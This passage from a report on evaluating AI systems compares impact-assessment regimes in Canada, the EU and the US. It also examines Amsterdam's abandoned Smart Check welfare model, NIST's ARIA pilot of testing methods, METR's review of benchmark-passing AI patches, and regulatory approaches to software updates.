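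IEEE 7010, a recommended practice from 2020, focuses on well-being, including people's health, work, community and satisfaction with life. Evaluators choose indicators for the people a system affects and track them over time. The hospital could survey nurses before the robot arrives and again six months later. It would also need to survey nurses on wards without a robot, in case something else, such as a pay freeze, had changed the answers.

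### Canada's scored questionnaire

Since 2019, Canada has required federal departments to assess the systems they use to make or support administrative decisions. The current version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about measures to reduce it, worth up to 77. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for these measures may deduct 15% from its risk score. The resulting percentage places the system on one of four levels, from little or no impact (Level I) to very high impact (Level IV).

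Higher levels bring stricter duties. From Level II upwards, the department must have experts review the system, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) notes that at Levels III and IV, a person must also make the final decision.

Small differences in the answers can therefore change the requirements a system must meet. Suppose a benefits system has a risk score of 90 out of 169, or 53%, which puts it on Level III. It stays there with 61 points for its safeguards, but a 62nd point takes it past the 80% threshold, which lowers its risk score to 76.5, or 45%. That moves it to Level II, which does not require a human to make the final decision.

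Departments that don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, because the department gets no credit for something it cannot confirm, but for questions about risks it can make the system seem less risky than it is. If the same department did not know the answers to three risk questions, and the true answers were worth 2 points each, its score would fall from 90 to 84 and the system would also drop to Level II.

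Adding points has some of the same problems as multiplying ranks. Questions about effects on people, including their rights, health and income, contribute at most 52 points, while questions about data contribute up to 55. A system with the maximum score for its effects on people and no other points would reach only 31%, or Level II. Real systems with such severe effects would probably score points elsewhere, but low scores on data can still offset severe effects on people in the total.

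Departments complete the questionnaire at the start of design, when they can still change the plan, and again before launch, to check that their answers describe the system they built. They must publish the final version of the questionnaire and review it on a schedule.

### European and American rules

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires organisations that use certain high-risk systems to assess the systems' effects on fundamental rights, such as privacy and equal treatment. These organisations include public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or price life and health insurance. A city that buys fraud-detection software must therefore do this assessment, while the company that sells the software must meet the Act's accuracy and testing requirements.

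Before first use, the organisation must describe how, when and how often it will use the system, whom the system may affect, the specific risks of harm, the arrangements for human oversight and what will happen if something goes wrong. It must then send the results to a national authority. The article does not require the organisation to weigh benefits against harms, and the authority does not have to approve the assessment before the system goes into use. The proposed postponement of the Act's duties for listed high-risk uses would move this duty too, from August 2026 to December 2027 at the latest.

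In the United States, memorandum M-25-21 from the Office of Management and Budget (April 2025) covers federal agencies' use of high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had a year to adopt minimum practices, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring and a way for people to appeal. The assessment must state the expected benefit, and someone in the agency who did not develop the system must review it. An agency must stop using a system that does not meet the minimum practices unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver.

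| | Canada | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Federal departments | Public bodies and some companies that use high-risk AI | Federal agencies that use high-impact AI |
| Form | Scored questionnaire with four levels | Written description, no score | Written assessment, no score |
| Expected benefit | Included | Not required | Included |
| Consequence | The level determines the safeguards | The organisation notifies an authority | The agency must stop if it misses the minimum practices, unless it has a waiver |

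### What published Canadian assessments reveal

Canada offers the best evidence on how such rules work because its departments publish their assessments. In April 2024, the public register had only 18 entries, according to CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*, while a research database listed 303 government uses of AI, as The Logic reported. Many of those uses may not have needed an assessment because they did not help to make decisions about people, so the two numbers don't measure how many departments broke the rule.

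By August 2024 there were 22 assessments, nearly half from the immigration department. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) reports that officials who oversee the process said quality had improved but still varied. IT departments had often completed the early assessments alone, without lawyers or specialists in the service concerned.

A department can complete an impact assessment without committing to a measurable result. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* includes an assessment of software that sorts a backlog of employment insurance claims. The form invites the department to give performance targets. The department answers that the software will reduce the backlog and improve service, but gives no number for either, so a reader could not tell from that answer a year later whether the software had succeeded.

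*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compared the assessment of a visa system with applicants' posts on Reddit. The system sorts temporary visa applications by risk. The official documents emphasised transparency and limited effects, but applicants could not tell how officials judged them and pieced together theories from one another's cases. They also described long waits as a serious harm, which the assessment did not adequately capture. People who post about visas online are probably more frustrated than most applicants, and the software may not have caused their delays. The study is still good evidence that the department overlooked an effect it could have measured.

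### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam took far more care than most organisations. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, software intended to send fewer welfare applicants to investigators and find a higher share of real errors. At the time, caseworkers decided which applications needed investigation. Investigators can demand bank records and visit people's homes, and more than half of their investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

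#### The safeguards

The City of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch public register of algorithms, lists assessments of data protection, human rights and AI impact, along with an ethics guide and a security check. The developers chose a model whose workings people can inspect. It used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Staff would check each flagged application before anyone investigated it, and a different employee would make the final decision.

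The city also consulted its data protection officer, a personal data commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, and all three approved. The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that included benefit recipients and their advocates, objected, which led the developers to use fewer variables and to drop age. The city continued the project even though the council called for an end to it in March 2022, arguing that checking every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

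#### Choosing a definition of fairness

The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and then tested it for bias. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four measures for the first version:

| Measure | Dutch citizens | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
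| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the first three measures and Dutch citizens worse by the last. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants wrongly flagged because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

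That choice had a drawback, since equalizing the share of all applicants wrongly flagged can widen the gap in the share of flags that are wrong. The first share equals the second multiplied by the share of applicants flagged. Suppose the model still flagged 53.0% of non-Dutch applicants but wrongly flagged only 13.7% of all non-Dutch applicants, the same as for Dutch citizens. Only 26% of its flags for non-Dutch applicants would then be wrong, compared with 39.6% for Dutch citizens, so the gap in the last row would grow from about 6 percentage points to 14.

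To correct the bias, the developers changed how much weight each past case had in training. They gave less weight to cases in which people with non-Western nationalities had made errors, and more weight to cases in which these people had made none. For people with Western nationalities, the developers did the reverse. In tests, the gap by nationality almost disappeared, and the model seemed to be 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

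The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do before they automate a decision. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch citizens, while the first model had been more likely to wrongly flag men and non-Dutch applicants.

#### The live pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had but was hardly any better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch citizens more likely than others.

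The reversed bias is harder to explain than the increase in flags, which has a plausible cause. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the model's cut-off score was too low for ordinary applicants and that the city could easily have raised it.

Some of the difference between men and women could be due to chance. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. The rate of wrong flags would be about 22% higher for women, but the 95% confidence interval would run from 7% lower to 62% higher. The pilot could therefore neither establish that the model was biased against women nor rule out a much larger bias.

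Accounts differ on whether the pilot had a proper comparison. The Pulitzer Center article says a person reviewed the same applications as the model. Lighthouse Reports, which worked on the same investigation, says the model replaced the caseworkers' first screening, so the city could not compare the two. The register says staff checked what the model flagged, which would not be an independent comparison. If caseworkers did not screen the same applications separately, the city had to compare the model with their earlier results, and any difference in results could be partly due to different applicants.

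#### The decision to stop

The project's manager wanted about 12 more months to improve the model, but acknowledged that the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias".

openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, gives a different account, in which the pilot did well on its chosen measures and the city council's concerns ended it. The figures that Lighthouse Reports obtained from the city make the first part of that account hard to accept, though politics clearly mattered too.

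Amsterdam spent about €535,000 on the project, then stopped it and returned applicants to caseworkers, whom its own tests had found to be biased. The city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on that bias. Amsterdam had the data for a full impact assessment, which would compare the software with the process it replaces and examine what happens if the city rejects the software.

The pilot found problems that the earlier assessments and tests had missed. But the city knew which groups to compare and which measure of fairness to use in the pilot because it had argued about both during the assessments. Without that work, it might have counted only the money saved.

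### The charge that assessments are paperwork

People who want a system to go ahead usually write its assessment, and they can treat the form as one more step towards approval. The Scottish Government's *Impact assessment in governments*, a review of research, also cites several studies in which officials carried out assessments after making the main decisions. Overlapping forms may add to the problem. After Dutch public bodies tried the human rights assessment that Amsterdam used, the Government of the Netherlands (2024) published lessons that included clarifying how this assessment relates to others.

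An assessment in San José, California, had little force of its own. The city had mounted cameras on a municipal vehicle to test whether they could detect potholes, tents and lived-in vehicles. Researchers from the institute Data & Society were running the assessment with local groups, whose members feared that the city would use the cameras to punish homeless people. According to *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Young and Kneese, 2025), the city dropped the detection of tents and lived-in vehicles only after *The Guardian* reported on the project. The assessment did influence the city's next focus, road safety, which residents had named as a priority.

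Supporters of assessments have three main replies.

#### Publication

Outsiders can use a published assessment to challenge a system. According to Kaye, the Canadian immigration department's assessments are the main public source of information about the automated systems that affect immigration lawyer William Tao's clients. One document showed that travel history and country of origin influenced how a work-permit system sorted applicants.

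Publication helps less when the text is vague or out of date. Amsterdam's register entry for Smart Check, last changed in September 2025, correctly lists the system as out of use but still includes a claim from before the pilot that the model can pick out suspicious applications better than staff can. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) found that entries in Canada's register of 409 government AI systems describe the technology but seldom the training, judgement and uncertainty involved in using it. Readers therefore learn that a system exists but not how to contest its results.

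#### Outside review

Canadian departments must publish an expert review, or a plain summary of it, before launch. Government of Canada (2025) guidance allows reviewers with very different degrees of independence, including university staff, civil society researchers, other government employees and outside vendors. A reviewer who hopes to win future contracts from the department lacks the financial independence that IEEE 1012 describes.

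Amsterdam's experience suggests that reviewers' interests matter as much as their expertise. The professional advisers approved the system, while the Participation Council, which represented the people who would live with its mistakes, opposed it. The council questioned whether the city should screen every applicant at all, which the city could not answer by testing for bias. This does not prove that the council predicted the results correctly, since the pilot was biased against Dutch citizens rather than migrants.

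#### The power to refuse

A reviewer's objection achieves little if the system's owner can ignore it. The Dutch government introduced SyRI, a system that combined personal data to detect welfare fraud, despite major objections from the data protection authority and the Council of State, its legal adviser. Activists had to go to court to stop it (Vervloesem, 2020, *How Dutch activists got an invasive fraud detection algorithm banned*).

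Owners sometimes stop their own projects. Rotterdam gave up developing an improved welfare model because it could not rule out bias, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register. Amsterdam stopped its project because an official had the authority to do so and expected critics to hold him responsible. Amsterdam's city council, by contrast, learned of the pilot only in the month it was due to start, and nobody asked the council to vote.

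A city could make it easier to refuse a system by writing the conditions for stopping into the assessment. Amsterdam could have agreed to end the pilot if the model flagged more applicants than caseworkers did, or if its rate of wrongful flags was higher for one group than another by a stated margin. The city would also have had to decide how many applications it needed to detect such a gap, and who could end the pilot if the project's manager asked for another year.

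## When different methods judge the same system

Amsterdam's welfare model seemed fair in the city's tests but not in its live pilot. Evaluators often get conflicting results like these and need to know why the results differ before deciding which to rely on.

### Three tests of the same chatbots

*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes the pilot of a NIST programme of the same name, which set out to compare evaluation methods. Five organisations submitted seven applications, each of which did at least one of three tasks: planning meals around someone's diet, planning travel, or discussing a television series without giving away the plot. The television task stands in for protecting confidential information, because testers can safely try to extract a plot twist repeatedly.

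NIST tested the applications in three ways:

- **Model testing:** A script sends fixed prompts. The eight prompts for the meal planner concern hamburgers and hot dogs for 4 July, with changing requirements such as a nut allergy or a budget of $50.
- **Red teaming:** People try to make the application break its rules, for example by getting it to suggest a recipe that contains an allergen.
- **Field testing:** People use the application as they normally would, for instance to plan a meal that suits their own diet.

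An application broke the rules if it released prohibited content or withheld permitted content, so a meal planner that refused every request would also do badly.

Annotators judged 508 of the resulting dialogues, and the red teamers and field testers filled in questionnaires. NIST converted the answers into risk scores from 0 to 10, where higher is worse. NIST (2025) gives example scores for three applications:

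| Method | Travel planner | Television | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

NIST warns that comparisons across the columns are not meaningful, because each column covers a different application doing a different task. So the scores don't show that the travel planner is safer than the meal planner. *Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) adds that the scores do not yet account for measurement uncertainty. NIST also sets no pass mark, so 6.30 is not a failing score.

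### What taking the worst score does

Each overall score equals the worst of the three scores above it, and a different method produced the worst score each time. A developer who had only field-tested the meal planner would have seen a risk of 2.80 instead of 6.30. Averaging the three methods' scores would have given 4.16.

Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024), in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*, wanted to prevent an application's strengths from hiding its weaknesses. Taking the worst score helps, but that score is more likely to be one that chance has pushed up. Suppose an application's true risk is 3 by all three methods, and each measurement is typically off by 1 in either direction. The highest of the three will average about 3.85. Adding a fourth method could raise the overall score but never lower it. Greenberg and colleagues note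 that some of the meal planner's highest scores come from small samples, and these contribute directly to its score of 6.30.

The rule also applies only at the top level. Below that, NIST mostly used averages, which can hide a weakness. In model testing, the travel planner scored 3.00 for breaking its rules, 0.62 for user dissatisfaction and 0 on three other questions, for an average of 0.72.

NIST used the median to score the field testers' questionnaires. The television application scored 5.00 on three questions, 1.67 on another and 0 on the last, so its median was 5.00 but its mean was 3.33. If NIST had used the mean, the application's field-testing score would have been 3.46 instead of 4.29, and its overall score would have been 3.55, the score from red teaming. Neither choice is wrong, but evaluators should choose between the median and the mean before they see the results.

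### How much depends on the annotators

People produced all the judgements behind these scores. Seven annotators made 1,582 annotations, and four of them assessed whether applications had broken their rules:

| Did the application break its rules? | Annotations |
|---|---|
| Yes | 185 |
| No | 445 |
| Unable to determine | 111 |
| Not assessed, because of an earlier answer | 223 |

More than a third of these annotations contain no verdict. Among the 741 cases in which annotators considered the question, the violation rate is 25% if none of the undecided cases was a violation and 40% if all of them were.

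Annotators trained on examples and met to discuss difficult cases. They were not told which method had produced each dialogue, though an attack is easy to recognise. In the calibrated results, only 49 of 267 decisions (18%) were "yes". The two sets of results may not cover the same dialogues, so the discussions may not have changed anyone's mind.

On the measure of low-value information, all three applications scored 4.69 in red teaming and either 7.41 or 7.42 in field testing. Three applications with different tasks are unlikely to be so similar, so the scores may reflect how annotators used the scale or how NIST processed the data more than the applications themselves.

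### Why the meal planner's scores differ

Greenberg and colleagues suggest three reasons why the meal planner's results differed between model testing and field testing. Users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, the application may handle isolated prompts badly, or the script may not resemble what people really ask.

Annotators answered the same five questions about dialogues from all three methods. In the published scores, the meal planner's average risk on those questions was 6.30 in model testing, 3.41 in red teaming and 2.84 in field testing. The annotators themselves found fewer problems in the field tests, so faults that users missed cannot be the main reason for the difference.

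The script is a plausible cause. One prompt is a complaint that the ingredients do not include cheese, which makes little sense when the application treats every message as a new conversation. NIST could check this by running the script as one continuous conversation, and then by sending the field testers' prompts automatically. If the risk score fell only in the second test, the script's content would be a more likely cause than the lack of a continuous conversation.

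Running all three methods takes many more people than running a script. One engineer usually ran the model tests, while the other methods needed 51 red teamers, 19 field testers, and annotators. In September 2026, NIST published a planning manual for this kind of evaluation.

### Code that passes the tests but not the review

The same work can also get different results from different judges. In METR's study *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four software maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a project, reviewed 296 patches by AI agents. The patches came from five models and covered 95 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Of these patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's automated tests.

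Depending on the model, the maintainers would have accepted about a third to a half of the AI patches that passed. METR also mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, without revealing who wrote what, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. To account for this strictness, METR divided the AI acceptance rates by 68%, so if maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted rate is 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the passing AI patches.

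The adjustment is imprecise. With 47 human patches, the 95% interval around 68% runs from about 55% to 81%, so an adjusted rate of 50% could be anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR's intervals leave out this uncertainty.

The maintainers gave three main kinds of reason for rejecting a patch:

- The code was poor, for instance because it was too long or ignored the project's standards.
- The patch broke other code.
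- The patch did not fix the fault, or had bugs of its own.

A patch that does not fix the fault is a more serious problem than one with poor style, because the tests should have caught the fault, whereas the benchmark was not designed to measure style. Missing finishing touches also don't explain all the rejections. Even when METR counted every patch that maintainers rated more than 80% of the way to acceptable, the models' scores were only about half their benchmark scores.

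The agents had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their patches after a review, so METR does not conclude that the agents cannot produce acceptable work. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the acceptance rate may be quite different now.

### Four causes of disagreement

Before looking for a cause, evaluators should check whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. If it is, there are four usual explanations:

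| Cause | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| A different quality measured | Tests check what code does, while maintainers also judge how it is written | Score the same outputs by both rules |
| Different users or inputs | Medical chatbots did better with complete scenarios than with people's own descriptions | Use the same inputs in both tests |
| Different conditions | A robot arm did worse in hardware than in simulation | Repeat one test under the other's conditions |
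| A different version | METR's trials of coding tools in early and late 2025 used different models | Run both versions on the same test |

METR's study of patches isolates the first cause unusually well because the tests and the maintainers judged the same code. METR's two trials of coding tools are much harder to compare because the developers and tasks changed along with the models.

The hospital's delivery robot completed 98% of its trips on the practice course but only 78% on the wards. Suppose the maker counts a trip as complete when the robot arrives, while the hospital also requires a nurse to collect the medicine. On 50 of the 500 ward trips, the robot arrived but no nurse was free to collect the medicine. By the maker's rule, the robot completed 440 ward trips, or 88%, so half of the 20-point gap comes from the different definitions of a complete trip.

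To explain the other half, the maker can park beds along the practice course and run the same software again. If the success rate falls to about 88%, the conditions explain the rest. If it stays at 98%, the hospital should compare the loads and destinations, then check whether the ward robot runs the same version. Causes can interact, for instance if only the old version has trouble with beds, so the share of the gap attributed to each cause may depend on the order of the checks.

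Similar results need checking too, because they can rest on very different underlying rates, as in the two analyses of Waymo's injury crashes.

### Evidence after an update

Test results apply to the version tested. Suppose the hospital wants to show, at 95% confidence, that its robot runs into someone on fewer than 1 in 1,000 trips. It needs about 3,000 trips without a collision, which takes six weeks at 500 trips a week. If the maker updates the software every month and the count restarts each time, the hospital will never have enough trips of its own. The maker could, however, pool records from many hospitals.

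Repeating the whole evaluation is excessive if an update only changes the colour of the screen, and nobody can repeat a five-year screening trial for each new version of the software. But makers can misjudge what an update affects, as Waymo did with the release that led some of its cars to drive past stopped school buses. A sensible compromise is to rerun all the quick tests after every update, and to repeat slower studies when those tests or the service records show a change.

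Regulators have found ways to approve updates without reviewing each one from the beginning. In the United States, makers of medical devices would otherwise have to make a new submission each time they wanted to change a device significantly, as McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that makers of AI devices submit a plan with three parts:

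1. The changes they intend to make.
2. How they will develop, test and introduce each change.
3. An assessment of the effects of the changes.

The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the maker can then make the planned changes without another submission. For example, a maker of breast screening software might plan to retrain it for a new scanner and release the update only if it finds at least 80% of the cancers in a fixed set of scans. Using the software to look for lung cancer would fall outside that plan.

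Vehicle regulators concentrate on how the maker manages updates. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021) covers software updates and makers' systems for managing them. An approval authority certifies the maker's system for up to three years at a time, according to Intecs Solutions (2021). The software company itemis says the maker must assess whether each update affects the vehicle's existing approval and be able to identify the software versions that the approval covers. If an over-the-air update fails, the vehicle must still work.

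The FDA's approach lets a regulator question the tests before the maker runs them, but it works only for changes the maker can foresee. The UN approach can handle unexpected updates, but it depends more on the maker noticing what has changed. A buyer can borrow from both by specifying in the contract which tests the maker must repeat after an update, and by recording the version number with every result.

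### Matching the evidence to the question

Because each method leaves something out, an evaluator should start from the decision at hand and choose methods that cover one another's blind spots:

| Evidence | Question it helps to answer | Typical cost | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Can the system ever break a stated rule? | Specialists' time to write the model; the check may take minutes | Anything missing from the model |
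| Safety case | Do the arguments and evidence together justify using the system? | Staff time and independent reviewers | Doubts that nobody raises |
| Benchmark test | Which system does better on these tasks? | Low, often one night of computing | Work unlike the tasks |
| Simulation and track tests | How does the system handle rare or dangerous situations? | A checked simulator, many runs and some track time | Situations nobody has modelled |
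| Red teaming | Can someone make the system misbehave on purpose? | Skilled testers' time | How often it misbehaves in ordinary use |
| Trial with users | Do people do better with the system? | High, from tens of thousands of dollars to years of work with 100,000 participants | Later versions and other settings |
| Records in service | How often does the system fail in actual use? | Low per trip, but years of use for rare events | Unreported failures and unfair comparisons |
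| External validation | Do its predictions hold for new people and places? | Access to records and reliable outcomes | Whether acting on the predictions helps |
| Incident investigation | How did this failure happen? | Weeks to almost two years of expert work | How often the failure happens |
| Risk or impact assessment | What could go wrong, and for whom? | Staff time and consultation | Effects that nobody foresees |
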